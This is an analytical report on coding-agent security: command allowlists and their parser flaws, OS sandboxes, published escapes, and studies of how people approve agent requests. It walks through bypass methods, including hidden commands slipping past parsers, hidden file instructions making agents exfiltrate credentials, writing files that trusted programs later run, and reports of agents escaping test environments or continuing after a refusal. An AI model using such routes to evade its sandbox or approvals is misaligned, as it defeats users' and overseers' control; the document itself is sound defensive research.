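A list of safe commands is hard to write because some options make an otherwise safe command unsafe. According to Anthropic's documentation, the search command `find` is on the read-only list, but using it with options that delete files or run other programs causes a prompt. A wildcard in a `find` command also causes one, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a file name that `find` reads as an option. Listing the running processes is safe unless an option includes their environment variables in the output. Moving to another folder and checking Git's status are each safe, but doing both in one command requires a prompt because the new folder may contain hooks that Git would run.

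Each of these exceptions depends on somebody knowing what the program can do, and programs gain new options. Plaskett found that Anthropic had clearly taken care over the list and regularly removed dangerous entries. Broad entries are especially risky. In a GitLab advisory (2025), Anthropic blamed an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" for letting an attacker read a file and send its contents over the network without a permission prompt.

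Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness as Deno's deny rules, because they allow anything their author forgot to include. Anthropic calls rules meant to restrict a command's inputs "fragile". Checking a command for a particular web address, for example, doesn't reveal what a variable will contain or where a server will redirect the request.

The Roo Code advisories show how repairs can continue for more than a year without closing the gap:

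- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771* (2025), published in August, concerns two pieces of shell syntax that the parser did not handle properly.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025), from two weeks later, concerns the way the shell fills in variables.
- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30307* (2026), from March, concerns commands nested inside the inputs of other commands.
- VulnCheck's *Roo Code Auto Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* concerns a joining operator missing from the parser's list.
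- VulnCheck's *Roo Code Command Injection via Parameter Expansion Parsing* concerns nested commands again, this time hidden inside a variable's default value.

VulnCheck classifies the last two as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", a standard category of software weakness. All five flaws affect only users who turned on automatic approval, which INCIBE notes is off by default.

There is little evidence on how common such defects are. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) had a language model review five files, mostly concerned with permissions, from open-source agent projects and reported 49 defects. One was a temporary approval that the code passed on as a permanent one. In another file, a language model was the only check, with no fixed rule behind it. The projects' automated checks had flagged none of the defects. However, Kwon's totals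 for the four classes of defect add up to 41, nobody showed that an attacker could exploit the defects, and the model fully identified two of the eight problems that a human reviewer had listed beforehand. The study is a reason to inspect permission code more closely, but it can't be used to estimate a defect rate.

### File rules and programs started from the shell

File rules can miss files opened through shell commands for the same reason. A call to a built-in tool such as Read includes the file name, so the harness can check it against the rules. But a Python program started from the shell can build the file name as it runs, after the harness has checked the command.

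In *Claude Code Permissions*, Freitag tested Claude Code's built-in tools with a rule against reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords. Claude Code refused to read the file and left it out when asked to list the folder. Freitag notes that Anthropic's documentation promised only a "best-effort attempt" to apply such rules across its built-in tools. A developer who ran the same test could easily overestimate how well the file was protected.

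The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* points out that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions, so the user has to add both a deny rule and a matching sandbox restriction. The built-in sandbox also doesn't run directly on Windows, so developers there have to use WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, or another form of isolation.

### Five advisories in four days

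Between 13 and 16 October 2026, advisories appeared for four coding agents and for the Claude Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents on Claude Code. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the five. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Product | What went wrong | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The parser missed a hidden command that the shell then ran | 8.8 | Version 2.25.4 |
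| Roo Code | The parser misread a redirection and approved a forbidden command | 8.8 | None; the project has closed |
| Junie CLI (JetBrains) | An untrusted project's MCP settings could run code | 7.8 | Version 26.8.3 |
| ZCode (Z.ai) | Opening a project started its MCP servers without asking | 7.8 | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | A session identifier could carry extra startup options | Critical | Version 0.2.121 |

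The Vibe and Roo Code flaws are parser differentials, meaning that the permission check and the shell interpreted the same command differently. Vibe used an established parser for shell syntax, but the parser could mistake a hidden command for plain text, and the shell would then unpack it at run time. Roo Code removed redirections, which send a command's output to a file, before checking the allowlist. It removed too much, so what remained looked like a permitted command.

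Roo Code's developers archived the project on 16 May 2026, one day after the final release. People can still install and run it, but it won't receive security updates, and Cornelißen advises switching to a maintained agent. At least four flaws, including the October one, affect the final version. The nested-command flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-63108*, is labelled "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning that support had ended before the flaw got its number.

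Junie and ZCode failed at an earlier stage, because they had no effective approval step for a project's MCP servers. In the ZCode demonstration, a manipulated tool description also led the agent to send a file of ZCode credentials to the attacker's server. Claude Code requests approval before it uses a project's MCP servers in an interactive session. In unattended runs and Agent SDK sessions, where it can't request approval, it loads them without a prompt, which is risky for anyone who runs it automatically on strangers' code.

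The SDK flaw has the highest rating, but it affected only applications that accepted a session identifier from an outsider, for instance through a web form. In those applications, an attacker could add an option that started any program they chose, regardless of the permissions the application had set. Anthropic released its fix on 17 July, three months before the advisory. Mistral released its fix a month before its own advisory, so developers who updated regularly were protected before either flaw became widely known.

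### How much weight the record can bear

An advisory is good evidence that a flaw existed but poor evidence of how many people it harmed. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* counts 34 published CVE records for Claude Code since 2025, three of them with a publicly known exploit. None appears in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. For the Roo Code flaw from March, OffSeq had no evidence of exploitation as of 15 November 2026, but it adds that this doesn't prove safety.

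The totals also vary by source. stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* lists 12 vulnerabilities for 2025 and 17 for 2026, five fewer in total than Radical Notion. Such lists may omit reports that a vendor fixes and closes as "informative". Claude Code's record is probably long partly because it is closely scrutinized. Plaskett calls its command checks a common place for researchers to look, and Anthropic publishes advisories for what they find.

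Many of these attacks also work only if the attacker's text gets the model to request the dangerous command. In Plaskett's tests, models often refused requests that resembled known malware but complied when the same action looked like part of building the software. Plaskett concludes that developers must design the harness on the assumption that the model could attempt something dangerous.

Vendors treat the permission prompt as a security boundary in practice, but their documentation is more reserved. When a flaw lets an agent skip a prompt, they fix it as a vulnerability, issue a CVE number and often push the fix to users automatically. Yet Cursor's *Agent Security* calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". In 2025 Cursor also wrote that it did not consider the allowlist a security control, although it fixed that year's allowlist flaw as a vulnerability.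 Anthropic directs users to the sandbox if they need enforcement that doesn't depend on a command's text. Zed, which makes another code editor with an agent, describes tool permissions in *Sandboxing* as "of limited use" when the agent wants to run a complicated script.

The two positions are compatible because the vendors' commitment covers whether a required prompt appears, not what a command does once it is running. Pillar would let agents run any command inside an isolated environment, but some commands can't run inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic says that in the sandbox's automatic mode, these commands go back to the ordinary permission rules, so a prompt may still be the last check on the commands that need the most access.

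## Tests of operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox restricts a command while it runs, so its protection doesn't depend on whether the harness parsed the command correctly. If the harness parses a hostile command differently from the shell and allows it, the operating system still blocks it from writing to a forbidden file. Evidence of how well this works comes from vendors' documentation, their accounts of their own failures, and researchers who have looked for ways to escape the sandboxes.

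### How the limits follow a command

When Claude Code runs `npm test` in its sandbox, the harness turns the user's settings into a set of limits and has the operating system start the command under them. The test runner starts other programs, which inherit the limits. If one tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the write and the program gets an ordinary error.

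Let *S*(*o*) be the uses of an object *o* that the sandbox permits. A sandboxed command *c* then has

*P*(*c*, *o*) = *P*(*u*, *o*) ∩ *S*(*o*)

and for any program *c*′ that it starts,

*P*(*c*′, *o*) ⊆ *P*(*c*, *o*)

Deno's permissions have no equivalent of the second line, because a program that Deno starts gets back everything the account can do.

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. It dates from 2007 and has been deprecated since 2016, but Chrome still relies on it. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* why Cursor chose it over three alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for the App Store, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Programs that the agent had written or altered could then have inherited Cursor's trusted status. Containers could run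 only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Cursor generates a Seatbelt profile from the user's settings, and the profile restricts a command and everything it starts.

Linux has no single equivalent, so developers combine several kernel features. Bubblewrap, a small open-source tool, starts a command in new namespaces, which are private views of parts of the system. Inside them, most folders may be read-only and there may be no network. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel), and Landlock restricts access to files and network ports. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex uses bubblewrap and keeps Landlock only as an older fallback. Cursor uses Landlock first and falls back to bubblewrap.

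Bubblewrap can cut off the network, but it can't allow some websites and block others. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a new sandbox for agents, lists this among the weaknesses of such tools. Developers need selective access because their commands constantly download packages. Claude Code therefore blocks a sandboxed command's direct access to the network and runs a proxy, a program that relays connections, outside the sandbox. When the command requests a connection to a named host, the proxy relays it if the host is on the approved list. Otherwise, the user or the automatic reviewer normally decides. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved host.

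### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose a hostile package runs during the tests and tries to steal the developer's SSH key, a file that gives access to servers.

If the sandbox limits only where commands can write, the package can read the key and send it to the attacker. Blocking access to the key file helps, but the tests also have to read the source code, which may be just as confidential.

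If the sandbox limits only the network, a malicious package can't immediately send out a stolen key. But it can add code to a file that the developer's terminal loads at startup, or change Claude Code's settings. The added code then runs outside the sandbox, with unrestricted network access, the next time the developer starts either program. One Claude Code setting removes the file limits but keeps the network limits, and Anthropic warns that commands could use it to widen their access in this way. A project's settings file can't turn this setting on.

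Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, it contained nothing unusual for the model or a reviewer to notice. Anthropic concludes that only limits on access to the network and the credentials would have stopped this. The exercise didn't test those limits, but the conclusion is sound because the operating system enforces them no matter who wrote the instruction.

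### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, introduced the Claude Code sandbox and reported that it had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks or accidents the sandbox prevented, and Anthropic's engineers may not work like other developers. Betts and colleagues reported that Cursor's agents stopped 40% less often with a sandbox than without one. The two percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each depends on how often that product asked for permission without a sandbox.

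The prompts disappear because Claude Code can automatically approve commands that run inside the sandbox. This suits commands whose worst effects lie outside the project, but it does little to protect the project itself. A sandboxed command can rewrite or delete the project's files without a prompt, even in manual mode, where the built-in editing tool would have asked. Codex limits the damage by making the folder with the project's Git history read-only, so an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox.

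### What the documentation leaves outside

The developer Simon Willison (2026) often complains that sandboxing products are poorly documented, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. The sandbox documentation for the three main coding agents is now fairly detailed, and much of the detail is about exceptions. The table compares their local sandboxes and gives the date of each product's documentation.

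| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Cursor (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, for shell commands in the recommended Auto-review mode |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shell commands, the programs they start and built-in file operations | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| Network at first | No approved hosts; new ones need approval | Off | A built-in list of package and developer sites |
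| If the usual mechanism is unavailable | Runs commands without a sandbox, unless set to exit | Tries a bundled helper and warns the user if that fails | On Linux, switches from Landlock to bubblewrap |
| How a command gets out | An approved retry, or a list of excluded commands | Approval, or a saved rule | The allowlist, or a retry that the reviewer approves |

Coverage is the most important difference. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the file or web tools, and hooks and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. Anthropic advises anyone who wants one boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

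A sandbox can also be missing without the user noticing. If a required package is absent or the system is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. An employer that relies on the sandbox should change that setting. The problem can arise on ordinary systems, since Ubuntu 24.04 and later block bubblewrap's namespaces by default. Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or a namespace is blocked, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

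Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the name of the host that a command requests and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload of stolen files. A command may even be able to name an approved host and reach a different one behind it. Codex also has a proxy, but it is off by default, so turning on network access alone lets commands reach the whole internet. Cursor's default list of approved hosts has dozens of entries, including cloud storage services where anyone can open an account.

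Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a flaw that let attackers steal a user's files through an approved host. Cowork's proxy had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on those servers, and the proxy let them through because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic now thinks of approving a domain as granting access to every function available there, and Cowork's proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential.

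Claude Code's network sandbox had two other flaws that let commands get around its limits, one of which let them send data to any server. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports that Anthropic fixed both without a public advisory, so counts of published advisories don't include them.

### How a command leaves with permission

Some commands can't work inside a sandbox, so each product has a way to run them outside it. In Claude Code, the model can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to approval. In manual mode the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the reviewer decides. But if the command matches an allow rule, the retry runs without a prompt. So a developer who once answered "don't ask again" for a command has also approved running it outside the sandbox.

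The sandbox's exceptions are widest for users who turn the prompts off. In `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code retries commands outside the sandbox without asking and lets sandboxed commands connect to unapproved hosts. Users who want the sandbox to replace the prompts in this mode need two more settings, one that forbids these retries and one that enforces the list of hosts.

Users can also permanently exclude a command from the sandbox. Docker's command-line tool, for example, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need it have to let it run with their full access. If an excluded command takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can change that file before the command runs.

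Cursor's developers found that agents often retried the same blocked command. They modified the harness so that it shows the model which restriction caused the failure, sometimes with a suggested request for more access. Agents then recovered from failures much better. The change also makes requests to leave the sandbox a normal part of the work, and a person or a reviewer has to judge each one.

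### Escapes that break nothing

In July 2026, the security company Pillar published seven ways to get around the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, write that in almost every case the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run or treat as safe. They describe four failure modes.

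| Failure mode | Findings | Products | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox blocks a list of known dangers and allows everything else | 1 | Antigravity | Google downgraded the report |
| Programs outside the sandbox treat project files as code | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) | Cursor fixed its three; Google downgraded the other |
| The harness trusts a command because of its name | 1 | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty |
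| A background service can do what the agent can't | 1 | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Fixed |

The largest group depends on what a modern code editor's extensions do when a developer opens a project. They look for the right version of Python, check Git for changes and load saved tasks. Some of this work runs programs or settings from the project folder outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command can write to a file *f* that an extension later runs as code, whoever chose the contents of *f* gets all the access in *P*(*u*, *o*), because the extension has that access.

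The background service was Docker's. A coding agent that can reach it can ask it to do things that the agent's sandbox forbids, because the service isn't one of the agent's child processes and doesn't inherit the sandbox's limits. Anthropic gives the same warning about Claude Code, which a user can let connect to Docker by changing a setting.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google accepted the two Antigravity flaws as valid but did not patch them. Google considered them difficult to exploit because the victim must trust a hostile repository or fall for some other trick. That reasoning fits the vendors' usual view that users are responsible for the folders they accept. It is less convincing for a sandbox, which is largely meant for cases where something in the project has already misled the agent.

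Pillar sells a product that watches for files passing from an agent to programs outside its sandbox, so it benefits if buyers see this as the central danger. The fixes and the bounty are good evidence that the flaws were real, but not of how often attackers use them. Pillar also goes too far in claiming that an agent able to write such files "was never sandboxed in the first place". The sandbox still blocks direct attacks, so an attacker needs a program outside it to act on the file, and a vendor can often prevent that.

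The main fix is to protect the dangerous files inside otherwise writable folders. Claude Code's sandbox denies commands write access to its settings and hooks, the editor's configuration and Git's hooks. Unlike a command rule, this protection applies while the command runs. Cursor protects Claude Code's configuration files as well as its own. In the code editor Zed, where the sandbox is on by default, the agent cannot request write access to Git's folder.

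These lists are useful, but like other deny rules, they are complete only if someone knows every file that a program outside the sandbox will run, and a newly installed extension can add another. Cohen and colleagues also propose running the helper programs under the agent's own limits. That still wouldn't protect developers who run the finished project in their own terminal, where the agent's code has their full access.

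### Virtual machines

A process sandbox shares the developer's operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel and files. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the computer it runs on, the host, and programs inside it can access only those of the host's folders that someone has shared.

Stronger isolation matters more as models get better at finding weaknesses. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of flaws that the testers had planted in containers. According to Sophos, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and entered other organisations' real systems.

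Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. The user picks a folder to share, and the user's stored credentials stay on the host. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside program could grant an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the harness out and left only the agent's code inside. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to reach other programs there. Both changes made the product easier to use and reduced what the virtual machine contains.

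Isolation also prevents an employer's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### Keeping credentials out

Cloud sessions isolate the agent further by running it on a separate computer. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a credential proxy adds the user's GitHub token to a push only after checking the session's own credential and the contents of the push, including whether it goes only to the permitted branch. Hostile code running beside the agent can't steal the token, but it can still use the access the proxy allows, such as by pushing a harmful change to that branch. A reviewer has to catch that change before anyone merges it.

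Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while a setup script installs what the project needs, then removes them before the agent starts. By default, the agent also works offline. These restrictions are simple and hard to get around, but the agent can't run tests that need the removed secrets. Cursor's cloud agents have a dedicated machine too, and they never ask for approval.

Developers can get part of this protection on a laptop. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands placeholders instead of real passwords and keys, as Deno Sandbox does. To do this, its proxy must decrypt the traffic, which is an experimental feature and off by default. On a Mac, the sandbox can only block access to a credentials file, so a program that needs the file stops working. Docker also keeps the agent's login outside the sandbox and has a proxy handle the sign-in.

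### The dispute over Cowork

On 20 March 2026, the security company Armadin reported to Anthropic that it could take control of Cowork's virtual machine on Windows. Anthropic replied four days later that this was not a vulnerability, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Armadin published the attack on 1 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes it. From the host, the attacker uses a Windows service that Cowork relies on to manage the virtual machine, and gains full rights inside the machine with no limits on its network access.

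An attacker outside the sandbox got in, although the headline's phrase "full sandbox escape" suggests that the agent got out. Anthropic correctly replied that the virtual machine is meant to protect the host from the agent. An attacker who already runs code as the user can read the user's files without using the virtual machine.

Armadin still found that an intruder could hide in the virtual machine, since the employer's security software can't inspect it. The Windows service also accepted commands from any program with Anthropic's signature. Armadin got its own code to run inside such a program, so the valid signature proved little about what the program was doing.

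A later report, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, describes a way to go in the opposite direction, from the virtual machine to a Mac's own files, which the virtual machine should prevent. Anthropic's answer to Armadin wouldn't apply here. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report as "informative" without directly fixing the problem. The next version of Cowork avoids it by running in the cloud by default, but people who choose to run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they tighten its configuration.

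Anthropic concludes from its own failures that established hypervisors and kernel features held up, while the parts it had built around them, such as Cowork's proxy, failed. Most of Pillar's findings also concern what surrounds the sandbox.

Users can test a sandbox's limits on commands themselves. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few harmless commands that the sandbox should block, and Codex has a command for running any program under its sandbox's limits. The operating system enforces these limits, so the agent's commands can't remove them by editing a file, as they might with a permission rule. These tests cover only commands, though. An MCP server on the same laptop may still have the developer's full access, and an editor extension may run whatever the agent has just written.

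## Experiments and usage data on people who approve requests

When a command can't run inside a sandbox, the developer is often asked to approve it in the middle of other work. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve individual actions as of April 2026. They note that a single task, such as reorganising a project's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

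Inattention to permission prompts is older than coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which phone users paid little attention to Android's permission requests and understood them poorly. It also cites research on browser warnings, in which the design of the warnings changed how people responded and repeated exposure dulled their attention.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

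For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

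Only 143 of about 1,050 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The sampling error in the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubts have to be about the study's design.

The refusal rate also fell during a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. That drop fits approval fatigue, but even the early testers let about 83% through, before they had much time to tire, so most of the failure must have another cause. They may not have understood the command, may have seen no reason to expect danger, or may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, and shorter sessions would not fix any of these.

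Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making its automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. Its account omits how often testers refused harmless prompts, how many testers were in the early and late groups, and whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If people who approve quickly are also more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, part of the drop comes from differences between the testers rather than from fatigue.

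The test environment is probably the biggest limitation. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and someone who believes a machine is disposable can reasonably approve almost anything on it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers protecting their own files might do better than 13.6%.

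Other features of the study would tend to make testers catch more dangerous commands than working developers do. The testers knew they were under evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. The planted command was obviously dangerous, while a real one may look like an ordinary test run. Each tester saw one such command in a single session, whereas many developers may go for months without seeing one, so they have less reason to keep looking. The catch rate for working developers could be higher or lower than in the study, but it would have to be several times higher for prompts to stop most dangerous commands.

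Willison wants more independent confirmation of other claims in the post, but he accepts its conclusion about people. He considers it clear that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps won't lead to safe behaviour.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in an earlier post. Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which may be true but can't be established from the rate alone.

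Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

*A* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *h*)

When nearly all requests are harmless, even a careful person approves nearly all of them. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and users never refuse a harmless one. A perfect reviewer (*h* = 1) approves 99.9% of requests, while someone who approves everything without looking (*h* = 0) approves 100%. Their values of *A* differ by *d*, which here is 0.1 percentage points.

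The 3% of prompts that users refuse are also weak evidence of danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many refusals are probably corrections to the work, unrelated to security.

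Claude Code can show users a plan, which outlines a whole task, before it starts work. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the approval rate for plans, which is only 61%, so people don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan contains many choices about how to do the work, so a user who read both equally carefully would still find more to object to in a plan than in a single command.

The planted command avoids this problem because the researchers know it is dangerous and can measure *h* directly. The result also helps interpret the overall approval rate. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts, while testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the planted dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people doing different work, but it suggests that people late in a session were hardly more likely to refuse a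 dangerous command than an ordinary one.

### Sessions that never show the prompt

Many users remove the prompts instead of answering them. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands by hand. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used `bypassPermissions` mode or answered "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off nearly all checks.

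Anthropic's figures for hand-written rules that allow every shell command or any interpreter add up to 48%, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all active users or only of those who wrote rules by hand. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule by hand wrote a very broad one, and in the second, about half did.

The catch rate for prompts is irrelevant when users have turned prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. Without automatic approval, users would face hundreds of prompts per session, according to the paper, which helps explain why they turn it on. Because the data covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often people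 use automatic approval without harm.

Experience seems to make people turn prompts off more often. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions and that the share rose with experience. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. So at least some of them have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work and stopping it when something goes wrong. This can be a reasonable way to catch misunderstandings, but it works poorly against commands that do their damage within a second.

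### Rules that people write in advance

If people tire of deciding case by case, they might do better by deciding the important questions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea in an experiment separate from the 30 public episodes described earlier. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions that covered email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. The assigned tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

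Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model first reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

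| | Approve every action (34 people) | Model reviews first (44 people) | User-written rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the design that required approval of every action and 14.5 points less than the design with a model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan found no reliable reduction in total time. Participants completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design.

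The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the prompts came later in the day, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 and an "allow" rule had let through 15. How cautious an "ask" rule is depends on how the person answers the prompt.

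The clearest case is private data, which no task in the scripted day required. Choosing "never" would have blocked every overreach involving private data without interfering with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was understandable because they didn't know which tasks were coming, but many of them then approved the requests.

In the condition shown in the second column, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so seven of the ten prompts they saw were for actions nobody had asked for. Participants still approved 46% of these actions. In this setting, removing the routine prompts did not make people more likely to refuse the rest.

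Yan warns against reading the experiment as a test of user-written rules alone, since the three designs also differ in when people decide and how broad each decision is. The higher approval rate in the last column is also hard to interpret, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. This possible bias doesn't affect the first row, which counts all seven overreach actions for everyone.

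Yan also added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people with rules, the gap was slightly larger. The day was imaginary and put no real money at risk. The whole study, including the questionnaires, took about eleven minutes on average. The study offers little evidence about developers, or about what happens after hundreds of prompts.

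### How developers decide and what they can't see

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Some look only at one part of the request, such as the file name.

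Respondents rely on quick signs of risk, and few try to work out everything a command might do. About three-quarters said they take more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only permission. More than half said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

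These habits are sensible but leave gaps. In the rebuilt Replit case, the prompt would have shown an expected request to run the tests, with no mention of deletion. Read-only access can also do harm if the agent can send what it reads to another computer.

The developers often lacked the information to make better judgements. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Several could follow the output but didn't know how the tool decides when to ask for permission or what happens to their data. One could not tell what the agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts for parts of a task) were doing. In the survey, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents do what they claim.

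The effect of refusing a request can also be unclear. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a harmless alternative or reached the forbidden result another way. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people distinguish between "don't run this command" and "don't attempt anything that needs my password".

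Wu and colleagues compared how developers review the code an agent writes with how they review the actions it takes along the way. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes, were more careful with four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

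Knowing about the risks was not associated with more care. Of the developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. This doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness, but it gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts.

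Both surveys recruited volunteers and depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people finished too quickly to have answered seriously.

### Why repeated approval may not be a preference

Some researchers want software to learn from a user's past answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about what data they would let an agent use and presented an early model that predicts such choices. If the predictions are accurate, the user would have to answer fewer prompts.

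Learning from users' approvals only works if an approval shows what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues found that people also approve requests for other reasons. A third of their respondents had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. Another often approved without much thought because of a deadline, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A system that learned from these people's approvals would repeat their hurried answers in cases where they might have stopped to think.

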